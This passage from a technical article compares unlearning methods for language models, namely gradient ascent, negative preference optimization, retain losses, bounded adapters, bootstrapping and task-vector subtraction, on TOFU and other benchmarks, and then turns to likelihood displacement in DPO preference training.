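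Ascent never passed on the 5% and 10% tasks. Forget quality peaked below 0.05, then fell to exponentially small values. But Zhang and colleagues tested only once per epoch on these tasks, which is every 6 or 7 steps on the 5% task and every 12 or 13 on the 10% task, so they could have missed a peak as short as the one on the 1% task.

Forget quality falls again because the test penalises a difference from the retrained model in either direction. Before unlearning, the model favours the right answers more than the retrained model does. Ascent narrows this difference but has no stopping point, so the model ends up favouring them less than the retrained model does.

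The repetition fits the squeezing effect, but neither group measured where the probability went, so this is only a plausible explanation. Another set of experiments does show that collapsed models make confident wrong predictions. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that ascent on passages from Harry Potter raised the perplexity of OPT-2.7B, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, from 16 to about $10^{71}$ on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that spread its probability evenly over OPT's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 50,000. The collapsed model's perplexity was far higher, so it must have been giving nearly all its probability to wrong tokens.

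### Why early stopping is hard to set

Zhang and colleagues say that in practice ascent often has to be stopped at the peak, but that the right stopping time varies between cases and "does not follow a discernible pattern". On the 1% task, a developer who stopped a few steps after the peak would already have lost much of the benefit.

A more basic problem is that finding the peak requires the retrained model, since forget quality is a comparison with it. TOFU supplies one, but a developer who had one for a real system would release it instead. Without one, the developer can track utility, which may still look fine after forget quality has peaked, or the probability of the forgotten text, for which they don't know the right final value. They could tune the number of steps on an invented forget set and hope that the same number works on the real one, but the variation that Zhang and colleagues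 saw makes this risky.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues' remedy keeps the direction of ascent but weakens the push as the model forgets. They start from the DPO loss, treat each answer in the forget set as a rejected answer with no preferred partner, and drop the term for the preferred answer. Let $r = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the response's probability relative to the reference model, which here is the model before unlearning. For one response, the NPO loss is

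$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + r^\beta\bigr)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss can't go below zero, which it approaches as $r$ goes to zero. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = W\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad W = \frac{2r^\beta}{r^\beta + 1}$$

so an NPO step is an ascent step multiplied by $W$. At the start $r = 1$ and $W = 1$, and the two methods are identical. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability has $r^\beta = 0.63$ and $W \approx 0.77$. At $r = 10^{-10}$, $r^\beta$ is 0.1 and $W$ is about 0.18.

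| Relative probability $r$ | $W$ for $\beta = 1$ | $W$ for $\beta = 0.1$ | $W$ for $\beta = 0.01$ | Plain ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1 |
| $10^{-10}$ | $2\times10^{-10}$ | 0.18 | 0.89 | 1 |

Because $r$ is the ratio for the whole response, a 50-token answer reaches $10^{-10}$ when the probability of each token drops by an average of 37%. A large enough drop in a single token's probability has the same effect. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* points out that all the tokens of an answer share the same weight, so once training has deeply suppressed one of them, the push on all the others fades too. For example, if an invented author's birthplace has become very unlikely, NPO mostly stops pushing down the ordinary words around it. This probably helps keep sentences fluent.

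The right-hand columns of the table suggest that NPO turns into plain ascent as $\beta$ shrinks, and a short expansion confirms it. For small $\beta$, $r^\beta \approx 1 + \beta\log r$, so

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\bigl(2 + \beta \log r\bigr) \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log r$$

The first term does not depend on the model, and $\log r$ is the ascent objective minus a constant. The loss still cannot go below zero, but it starts at $(2/\beta)\log 2$, which is so far above zero that training can lower it almost without limit.

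### Linear and logarithmic divergence

Zhang and colleagues prove how fast the parameters drift under each method in logistic regression, a model with two possible labels and a single layer of weights. They assume that there are no more forget examples than parameters and that the examples barely overlap. The distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$ under ascent, and in proportion to $\log t$ under NPO.

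A single example shows why. Let $D$ be how far training has lowered the logit of the label to forget. Under ascent, $D$ grows linearly once that label is unlikely, as in the earlier two-token example. NPO multiplies the step by $W$, which by then is roughly proportional to $e^{-\beta D}$. Treating the steps as continuous gives

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = c\,e^{-\beta D} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + \beta c\,t)$$

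for some constant $c$. So NPO doesn't converge to a finite point either; it just slows down. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push halves for about every 7 units that the logit has fallen, and early on the logarithm still looks much like a straight line.

The theorem supports weaker conclusions about collapse than it may seem to. It measures distance by how much the predictions on the forget examples have changed, and it doesn't cover predictions on anything else. It also assumes plain gradient steps, while the language model experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam. If the weights of all forgotten answers shrink together, AdamW's rescaling of the gradients partly cancels the shrinkage. $W$ can still shift the emphasis to answers that the model has not yet forgotten and, if there is a retain loss, let that loss dominate the later updates.

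In a small simulation with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep, most methods, including ascent, came very close to the retrained model on the forget examples within 1,200 steps. But ascent kept making predictions on the retained examples worse, even with a retain loss. With NPO and a retain loss, those predictions worsened slowly and then levelled off.

On TOFU's 5% task, only methods based on NPO scored above the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. On the 10% task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that exceeded that threshold while keeping most of the model's utility. The resulting model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, as a model retrained without their data would.

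This success has not carried over well to other models. *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, from July 2026, tested 14 methods on Llama-3.2-1B, including NPO and seven variants of it. None passed 0.05 on the 10% task, and the best reached about 0.001. NPO's weaker push may have a cost as well: *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that plain ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does. (Whether any of these methods removes the knowledge, or just the usual way of expressing it, is a separate matter.)

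### What a retain loss adds

A retain loss trains the model on data it should keep while the other term pushes down the forget set. The simplest version, gradient difference, subtracts the loss on the forget set from the loss on the retain set:

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{forget}}$$

Another penalises the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on retained text. Maini and colleagues found that retain data helped, but the runs were unsteady. Under gradient difference, utility fell steeply while forget quality improved, then partly recovered as forget quality declined. The damage also depended on how close a topic was to the forgotten authors. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5% of the data, its answers became much worse for the other invented authors and somewhat worse for real authors, but hardly changed for world facts.

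When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss in NPO from 0 to 2 on the 10% task, they were surprised that forget quality rose along with utility. A weight of 5 lowered forget quality again. Their explanation is that the retrained model still writes well-formed answers about authors absent from its training data, so a model that can no longer write grammatically doesn't resemble it. Training on retained data preserves the sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts. With retain-loss weights of 5 and 12, NPO could forget 50% and 90% of the authors respectively, with forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55.

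NPO is much less safe without a retain loss. Pang and colleagues list results from earlier work on MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles. Plain ascent and NPO both reduced Llama 2's score for knowledge of the retained articles from 55.2 to 0.0. Adding a retain loss to NPO kept that score at 40.5, but knowledge of the forgotten articles then fell only from 63.9 to 54.6, while a retrained model scored 33.1. NPO's slower divergence evidently did not protect the model here. The retain loss protected it but also prevented most of the forgetting.

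Ascent with a retain loss can still fail in larger models. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, gradient difference left Llama-3.1-8B with a utility of 0.001 on the 10% task, while the other methods scored between 0.07 and 0.15. The model could barely produce a correct answer about real authors or world facts, but it still got 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 67.0% before unlearning. Collapse on TOFU therefore mostly affects what the model writes, and a developer who checked only multiple-choice scores could miss it.

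### Attempts to stabilise ascent

Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, trace the instability to the model's weights. They argue that the loss on a target can't grow without bound unless the logits do, because it is at most the gap between the largest logit and the target's logit, plus the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The logits are the last layer's weights times the features that enter it. So either the features stay bounded and the weights must grow without limit, or the features are unbounded and the gradient on the last layer becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, since the error $p - e_y$ doesn't shrink under ascent.

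The theorem concerns a plain feedforward network whose loss goes to infinity. Many language models rescale their features just before the last layer, and developers often freeze that layer during finetuning. When both are true, the loss has an upper bound, though it may be very high. Still, Garg and colleagues saw gradient norms in Phi-1.5 reach $10^5$ within 1,000 steps of gradient difference.

They trained with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and learns a small correction $AB^\top$ to it. Their fix passes every entry of the correction through a bounded function, tanh or a sine, so no entry can exceed 1 in size. This kept the gradient norms between 10 and 100. The table gives the results they report for Phi-1.5 on the 10% task, some of which they took from earlier papers.

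| Method | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | $1\times10^{-17}$ | 0.52 |
| Plain ascent | $2\times10^{-13}$ | 0.00 |
| Ascent with retain loss | $3\times10^{-9}$ | 0.36 |
| NPO | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.37 |
| Ascent with retain loss, tanh-bounded LoRA | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Ascent with retain loss, sine-bounded LoRA | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Entropy maximisation with retain loss, ordinary LoRA | 0.79 | 0.52 |

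These results are impressive for a method that still uses gradient ascent. Boundedness alone doesn't explain them, since tanh and the sine are both bounded but their results differ quite a bit. The last row, entropy maximisation, matters more for the case against ascent. It trains the model towards evenly spread predictions on the forget set, which gives it a definite target, and it does nearly as well without bounded adapters. Garg and colleagues overlook this row when they claim an improvement of about three orders of magnitude over the strongest baseline.

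Other researchers replaced the ascent term with a bounded loss. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) uses an inverted hinge loss and reports that it largely preserves utility on TOFU where ascent does not. But preserving utility is easy if the model forgets little, and in Garg and colleagues' comparison, that loss on its own had a forget quality of about $2\times10^{-17}$, hardly different from no unlearning.

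Pang and colleagues keep gradient ascent but pair each answer to be forgotten with several harmless ones. A smoothing rate, borrowed from label smoothing, sets the balance between them. On TOFU's 1% task, forget quality for OPT-2.7B rose from 0.054 under plain ascent to 0.40. For Llama-2-7B, it stayed at 0.0068 when the harmless text came from the retain set but reached 0.27 when GPT-4o-mini wrote it.

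The differences are smaller than they look. With 40 questions, the p-value can take only certain values, and the reported ones correspond to widest gaps of 12/40 and 8/40 for OPT, and 15/40 and 9/40 for Llama. Plain ascent on OPT only narrowly passed the threshold, and a gap one question wider would have failed. On the Harry Potter passages, even with harmless text mixed in, OPT's perplexity was still about 670,000 at the best setting in the main results, which is worse than uniform guessing.

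Plain ascent also fails on a newer model. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* includes it as a counterexample on Llama-3.2-1B, where utility fell to 0.000. In a logged run, the loss on retained text climbed into the hundreds within about ten steps. The evidence is limited, because the paper ran ascent from only one of five starting models, and in the logged run that model had already been through unlearning with a variant of NPO. But the loss is similar in scale to that in the earlier collapse of OPT, where a perplexity of $10^{71}$ means an average loss of 164 per token.

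### A few steps that helped

By contrast, Yoon, Jang and colleagues found that gradient ascent could improve language models in *Gradient Ascent Post-training Enhances Language Model Generalization* (2023). Their method, GAP, ran a few steps of ascent on random, unlabelled text, using models with 350 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The models got better at tasks they had not been trained on, and across 12 tasks some became comparable to models two to three times their size. The gains were most reliable when the text was unlike the models' original training data.

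This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ascent is inherently destructive. The strength of the push doesn't explain the difference. TOFU's answers start out memorised, with token probabilities near 1, so the initial push on them is weak. Random text contains many tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and the push on those is close to full strength from the first step, which would, if anything, make GAP more dangerous per step.

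A more likely explanation is that GAP stops before the model has moved far. TOFU's runs also look mild at that stage. In Pang and colleagues' results on the 1% task, plain ascent lowered the utility of Llama-2-7B only from 0.624 to 0.599. But the learning rate and starting point matter as well as the number of steps. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, about ten steps were enough to wreck the model.

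The two kinds of experiment also have different criteria for success. GAP succeeds if scores on other tasks go up, whether or not the model still remembers the random text. A developer can measure those scores directly and keep the best checkpoint. Unlearning has to lower the probability of particular answers to what it would be in a model that the developer doesn't have, which may take so many steps that the model's other abilities degrade. These differences don't explain why GAP improves a model instead of just leaving it unharmed.

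## Unlearning that suppresses the wording but not the knowledge

NPO and a retain loss can keep a language model fluent while it unlearns TOFU's invented authors. But a fluent model can score well on the usual measures and still state the facts in different words. It is also unclear whether raising the loss on unwanted data moves a model towards the one that retraining without that data would have produced, and in some simple cases it moves the model away from it.

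### A good score and the same answer

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used NPO to make Llama 3.2 1B forget 10% of TOFU's authors. When asked what language one of these authors, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, typically writes her books in, the original model repeated its training answer, that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, it replied "She mainly writes in English."

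The model had forgotten a lot by the automatic measures. The length-corrected probability of the training answer dropped from 0.98 to 0.06. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two answers share in the same order, allowing gaps, dropped from 1.00 to 0.20. A version of the truth ratio in which lower means more forgetting dropped from 0.63 to 0.34. Plain ascent scored even better, with 0.00 on all three measures, because the model answered every question with "always always always".

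Li and colleagues call the NPO result spurious unlearning. The single answer about English is weak evidence, since a model never trained on text about this author might well give the same answer. Another of their examples is harder to explain by chance. They prompted an 8-billion-parameter model for a book by Xin Lee Williams with the same theme as "The Town That Drowned". After NPO, the model still gave "The Village That Vanished", the exact title in the training data, although the probability score for the training answer was only 0.17.

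### Where the probability goes

To see whether such answers were typical, Li and colleagues sampled varied responses from the original model and sorted them by probability into a top 20%, a middle 40% and a bottom 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how close each response was in meaning to the training answer. The top group was the closest. NPO's answers scored just below it and above the middle group, while a retrained model's answers were considerably less similar. Lucky guesses don't explain the difference, because the retrained model can guess too.

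They also tracked the log-probability of each group during unlearning. Under both ascent and NPO, the top group at first became more likely as the training answer became less likely. The top group kept its gains under NPO, but under ascent it lost probability too when the model collapsed.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the squeezing effect, though the term applies only loosely here. A true squeeze requires pushing down an output that is already unlikely, and the model starts out almost certain to produce these training answers. Paraphrases gain probability at this stage because they are the next most likely outputs. A true squeeze can begin only once the original wording has become unlikely.

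The loss also does little to remove the fact itself. Training lowers the probability of *English* after "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in", but never trains on the context "She mainly writes in". Any change there depends on how similarly the model represents the two contexts. NPO also scales down its gradient as the whole answer becomes less probable. The training answer has roughly 17 tokens, so a drop from 0.98 to 0.06 per token makes it more than $10^{20}$ times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, NPO's weight is then about 0.02, so training has nearly stopped while the model still gives the right language.

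### Pushing down the model's own answers

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose pushing down the model's own confident answers along with the training answer. They call this bootstrapping and describe a token version, BS-T, and a sequence version, BS-S.

BS-T replaces the single target token $y$ with a mixture

$$t = (1-\lambda)\,e_y + \lambda\, q$$

where $q$ is the model's current distribution over its $k$ likeliest tokens, rescaled to add up to one. Ascent on this mixture changes the logits by $\eta\,(p - t)$. It is worth checking what this does when the top $k$ tokens already hold nearly all the probability, as they often do in a language model. Then $q$ is almost the same as $p$, and

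$$\eta\,(p - t) \approx (1-\lambda)\,\eta\,(p - e_y)$$

which is ordinary ascent with a smaller step. In the dinner example, with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 2$, a push against *eggs* raises *pasta* from 0.70 to 0.791. Plain ascent raises it to 0.815, and plain ascent with a step 0.8 times as large raises it to 0.795. So BS-T can do little against the squeeze unless the probability is spread well beyond the top $k$ tokens, or developers use the optional temperature setting to make $q$ differ from $p$.

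BS-S is a more convincing answer to the problem. It samples complete responses to each question in the forget set and adds them to the set. If the model writes "She mainly writes in English", training can now push down *English* in that context. Developers can sample once from the original model, which is off-policy, or resample during training, which is on-policy and can catch paraphrases that appear only later. Li and colleagues' theory covers only the off-policy form. The extra text also increases memory use, and training with more than five samples per question ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

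The table gives their scores for forgetting 10% of the authors with Llama 3.2 1B. All the unlearning methods include a retain loss.

| Model or method | Aggregate | Forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| BS-T | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| BS-S | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Retrained model | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

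The aggregate is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The forgetting score combines four automatic measures, including the probability of a paraphrased answer, and the utility score includes a check for gibberish. BS-S comes closest to the retrained model, but most of its lead over NPO is in utility. NPO already matches the retrained model on forgetting, at 0.58. The aggregate relies on much the same kind of measures that Li and colleagues criticise for missing paraphrases, so it can't show that BS-S has fixed the problem.

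The judge's ratings should resolve this, and Li and colleagues report that both versions beat the older methods on them. However, their printed instructions for the similarity rating define 5 both as successful unlearning and as "identical meaning" to the answer the model should forget. They may have reversed the scores without saying so, but the comparison is hard to interpret as printed.

The sample answers are mixed. For a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the BS-T model gave a fluent but false answer, that she writes in "the Taiwanese dialect", while the BS-S model produced a garbled sentence about "her commonplace language". For a question about another author, Aysha Al-Hashim, the BS-S model still gave a true answer, that her books "are translated into many languages".

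On a benchmark built from the Harry Potter books, both versions reduced the scores for verbatim recall and factual knowledge to zero. Li and colleagues count this as complete forgetting, but the retrained model, which can still guess, scored 0.14 and 0.30. They say they aim to make the unwanted answers and all rephrasings of them improbable, which is a different goal from matching a retrained model.

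### Doing well on forgotten data

How well a retrained model should do on the forget set depends on what is in the set. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, study this with image classifiers and logistic regression, not language models. Suppose the forget set is a random sample of the training data. The retrained model has never seen these examples, so to that model they are no different from new test examples, and its accuracy on them should match its test accuracy up to chance. For a forget set of $n$ examples,

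$$P\bigl(|\text{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{forget}}| \ge \epsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3%.

A classifier that labels 93% of new images correctly should also label roughly 93% of the images it has "forgotten" correctly. The original model may get nearly all of those right, so unlearning should lower its accuracy on them a little and then stop. Gradient ascent that continues past that point makes the model worse on the forget set than retraining would, and it also makes the model worse on new images, because they come from the same distribution. Likewise, a model retrained without some of TOFU's fictional authors should do as well on them as on any others it has never read about.

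Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested ascent on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs either hardly changed the model or broke it, with or without descent on the retained images. When the forget set was just ten random images, some runs of plain ascent came close to the retrained models, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, which are as hard to find in advance here as on TOFU. The researchers warn that picking the best of many runs afterwards can make ascent look as if it works. In another test, some runs removed 0.2% of the data without damaging the model, using about a quarter of the computation that retraining needs.

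### A step in the wrong direction

A random forget set resembles the retained data by construction. Logistic regression shows that less overlap can be enough to mislead ascent. Take a data set of 1,000 examples, of which a developer wants to keep 900 and remove 100. One feature is present in 100 of the retained examples and 5 of the others, and wherever it is present it points to the correct label. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues assume that the features do not interact, so each weight can be worked out separately. They also replace the logistic loss with an exponential one, which is easier to solve. If a share $f$ of the examples has the feature, the part of the loss that depends on its weight $w$ is

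$$f e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2} w^2$$

The first term rewards a large weight and the second, a ridge penalty, holds it down. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so $\lambda w = f e^{-w}$, or

$$w e^{w} = \frac{f}{\lambda} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = W\!\left(\frac{f}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $W$ is the Lambert function, defined as the solution of exactly this kind of equation. It rises with $f$. Descent–ascent subtracts the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on the retain set, so it has the same solution with the difference between the two shares in place of $f$. With $\lambda = 0.1$:

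| Training | Share $f$ | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| All the data (before unlearning) | 105/1,000 = 0.105 | 0.585 |
| Retained data only (retraining) | 100/900 ≈ 0.111 | 0.606 |
| Descent–ascent | 100/900 − 5/100 ≈ 0.061 | 0.407 |

Retraining without the forget set raises the weight, because the feature is more common in the retained data than in the forget set. Ascent lowers the weight, because the five forgotten examples that have the feature all support a positive weight, so raising their loss pushes the weight down. The model starts 0.021 away from the retrained solution and ends up 0.199 away. Stopping early doesn't help, since the weight moves the wrong way from the first small step.

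The retain loss alone is the retraining objective, and minimising it would give exactly 0.606. Subtracting the forget loss removes the forgotten examples a second time, so any positive weight on the ascent term makes the answer worse in this example. However, a neural network that already fits the retained data may barely move under descent on the retain loss alone, which is one reason developers add ascent.

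The weight moves in the wrong direction when 2 to 11 of the forgotten examples have the feature. With 12, the feature is more common in the forget set than in the retained data, and retraining and ascent both lower the weight. But retraining lowers it only from 0.609 to 0.606, while descent–ascent lowers it to −0.10. With 15 or more, the combined objective has no minimum, and the weight can fall without limit.

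Finetuning on the retained data afterwards doesn't always repair such damage. It would in this logistic model, because the retain loss has only one minimum, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues built a small non-linear example in which it fails. Four of the training points sit at the same place, and the developer wants to remove two of them. Retraining without those two leaves the decision boundary almost where it was, because the other two are still there. In descent–ascent, the push on the removed two cancels the pull of the remaining two, so the model trains as if all four were gone and the boundary moves to a worse position. That position is a local minimum of the retain loss, so further descent on that loss can't get the model out.

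These are tiny models, as Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge, and the numbers in the worked example depend on choosing a feature that is rarer in the forget set. A language model has many overlapping features, some rarer there and some more common. The example therefore can't predict the overall effect of ascent on such a model, but it shows that a small amount of ascent does not necessarily move a model towards the retrained one.

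### Why overlapping data resists ascent

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, also find that overlap between the two sets makes unlearning harder, but they ask a different question: does a trained model leave its old minimum at all? They assume that the minimum fits every example perfectly, so near it the gradient depends only on how sharply each example's loss curves. Let $d$ be the model's distance from the minimum in some direction, $h_r$ and $h_f$ the average curvature of the retain and forget losses in that direction, and $a$ the weight on ascent. Ignoring the noise from random batches, each step multiplies $d$ by

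$$1 - \eta\,\bigl[(1-a)\,h_r - a\,h_f\bigr]$$

If the loss on the retained examples curves strongly in the same direction as the loss on the forgotten ones, descent pulls the model back and ascent makes no progress. If only the loss on the forgotten examples curves in that direction, the factor is above 1 and the model moves away. Chang and Khanna's full theorems include the batch noise and give thresholds in terms of coherence, their measure of how well the examples' curvatures line up. The higher the coherence, the harder it is for the model to move away.

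Memorised data should therefore be easier to forget. A model's curvatures align closely when it has learned a pattern common to all its examples, but not when it has memorised the noise in each one, because random noise in different examples points in nearly unrelated directions. Chang and Khanna tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images, training a network to fit them perfectly, and running descent–ascent to forget 10% of them. After 400 steps, the average loss on the forget set was 1.4 with the least noise and 5.5 with the most, although the results varied a lot between runs.

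However, Chang and Khanna's criterion of success is generous, because it only requires the model to leave its old minimum. A model that answers "always always always" would pass. In the logistic example, leaving the old solution was the mistake. The loss on the original text rises whether a model has lost a fact or only the wording, so a higher loss doesn't show which was lost. Chang and Khanna add that verbatim memorisation in language models may involve mechanisms outside their theory.

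### Memorising first, then moving the other way

If repeated ascent is so unreliable, it may be better to avoid it. Huang and colleagues instead train the model to memorise the forget set, then take one step in the opposite direction, with its length set by $\alpha$. On the BBC articles of MUSE-News, this works much better than ascent or NPO without a retain loss, which wiped out the model's knowledge of the retained articles.

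| Llama 2 model | Verbatim recall of forgotten articles | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 |
| $\alpha = 4$ | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
| $\alpha = 8$ | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 |

Knowledge of the retained articles hardly changes until $\alpha$ reaches 8, which is an improvement on gradient ascent. Huang and colleagues treat lower scores on the forgotten articles as better and use $\alpha = 4$ by default. If the goal is to match the retrained model's scores, $\alpha = 4$ causes far too much forgetting, and a value between 1 and 2 fits better. But a separate privacy measure, on which the retrained model scores 0, suggests a value between 4 and 8, since it was −58.8 at $\alpha = 1$, −19.8 at 4 and 35.8 at 8. The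 developer must choose $\alpha$ instead of a stopping time, and still has no retrained model to guide the choice. Trying several values is quick, since computing five models took less than five seconds after the memorising run.

On TOFU the gains are smaller. The best forget quality for Llama-2-7B was 0.068, compared with 0.014 for gradient ascent and 0.007 for NPO. That just passes the usual threshold of 0.05. But two methods that train the model to reply that it doesn't know also pass, at 0.054.

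Huang and colleagues also found that their method's final step moves the parameters in a similar direction to NPO. This suggests that memorising first makes unlearning safer without greatly changing where the parameters end up. Memorising first would not obviously fix the logistic example either. Ignoring the ridge penalty, learning the five forgotten examples better raises the feature's weight, so a step in the opposite direction lowers it, just as ascent does.

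### When suppression is enough

Most of these criticisms judge unlearning against a retrained model, but some developers don't need to match one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes: suppressing an output, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, defined as equivalence to a retrained model. The paper concludes that none of the methods it reviewed achieves true forgetting. But it argues that suppression is sufficient for copyrighted text under ordinary use, because the harm lies in reproducing the text, while personal information requires at least weakened representations and hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting.

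By that standard, "She mainly writes in English" could be a success if the developer only needed to remove the wording of a protected sentence, but it is a failure if the goal was to remove a private detail about a real person, because the answer still reveals the fact. Chang and Khanna likewise point out that no single definition of unlearning suits every purpose.

Suppression still worsens the model's predictions on everything that shares features with the suppressed text. In the logistic example, descent–ascent would work for a developer who only wanted a higher loss on the five forgotten examples. But the 100 retained examples with the same feature depend on the same weight, so that feature's contribution to the loss on each of them would also rise, from 0.56 to 0.67.

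## Preference training that makes both answers less likely

Unlike unlearning by gradient ascent, preference training shows the model what to write instead, because every rejected answer comes with a preferred one. During DPO, however, the preferred answer commonly loses probability too, just more slowly than the rejected one. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. It can be harmless, but in one of their experiments, models trained to refuse unsafe requests ended up refusing far fewer of them.

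### A loss that depends only on the gap

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley–Terry model of human choice. It assumes that each answer has a reward $r$ and that people prefer answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Instead of training a separate reward model, DPO uses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference model. For one pair, the loss is

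$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log a, \qquad a = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

The bracket measures how far the gap between the two log-probabilities has widened relative to the reference model. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta(1-a)\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y^+) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi(y^-)\bigr]$$

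The weight $\beta(1-a)$ is the shared factor mentioned earlier, which scales the upward and downward pushes equally and shrinks as the gap widens. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| Change in $\log\pi(y^+)$ | Change in $\log\pi(y^-)$ | Widening of the gap | Loss | Weight $\beta(1-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| +10 | −20 | 30 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| −20 | −50 | 30 | 0.049 | 0.005 |
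| −100 | −130 | 30 | 0.049 | 0.005 |

The last three rows have the same loss, although the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times more likely in the first of them and $10^{43}$ times less likely in the last. This is possible because a comparison shows which of two answers is better but not how good either is, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no preference. If the data compared every possible answer to a prompt, the requirement that probabilities sum to one would determine each answer's probability. But preference datasets usually have only two answers per prompt, and the loss does not constrain the probabilities of the rest.

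A little algebra shows when the preferred answer falls. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step on the pair, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes in proportion to

$$\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle$$

and that of the rejected answer in proportion to $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \lVert g^-\rVert^2$. The gap changes in proportion to $\lVert g^+ - g^-\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the loss goes down whatever happens to the two answers separately. The preferred answer loses probability when $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ exceeds $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$. That requires the two gradients to point in fairly similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient to be the longer one. For example, if $g^+$ has length 1, $g^-$ has length 3 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, the preferred answer falls by 0.5 units and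 the rejected one by 7.5.

Developers usually finetune a model on the preferred answers before DPO, which makes this more likely. The model then already predicts those answers well, so $g^+$ is smaller. The weight $\beta(1-a)$ can't correct the imbalance because it multiplies both pushes. It also starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair, even when the rejected answer was already very unlikely under the reference model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which applies Ren and Sutherland's analysis to models that handle images as well as text, attributes the problem to these "easy negatives", where the weight often reduces the downward push too little.

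### Everything tracked went down

Ren and Sutherland observed this in six models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They drew 5,000 random examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. They finetuned the models on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on fixed pairs that the models had not written. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked text that training never used, including ChatGPT's paraphrases of both answers and random English sentences.

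During the first stage, the preferred answers became steadily more likely. The rejected answers and the paraphrases also gained a little at first, since they resemble the preferred answers, and then declined. During DPO, all of the tracked responses became less likely. The rejected answers fell fastest, followed by their paraphrases, then the paraphrases of the preferred answers, and then the preferred answers. The gap between preferred and rejected answers therefore widened, which is what lowers the DPO loss. But the probability lost by the preferred answers did not go to their paraphrases, the obvious alternatives, since those fell even faster.

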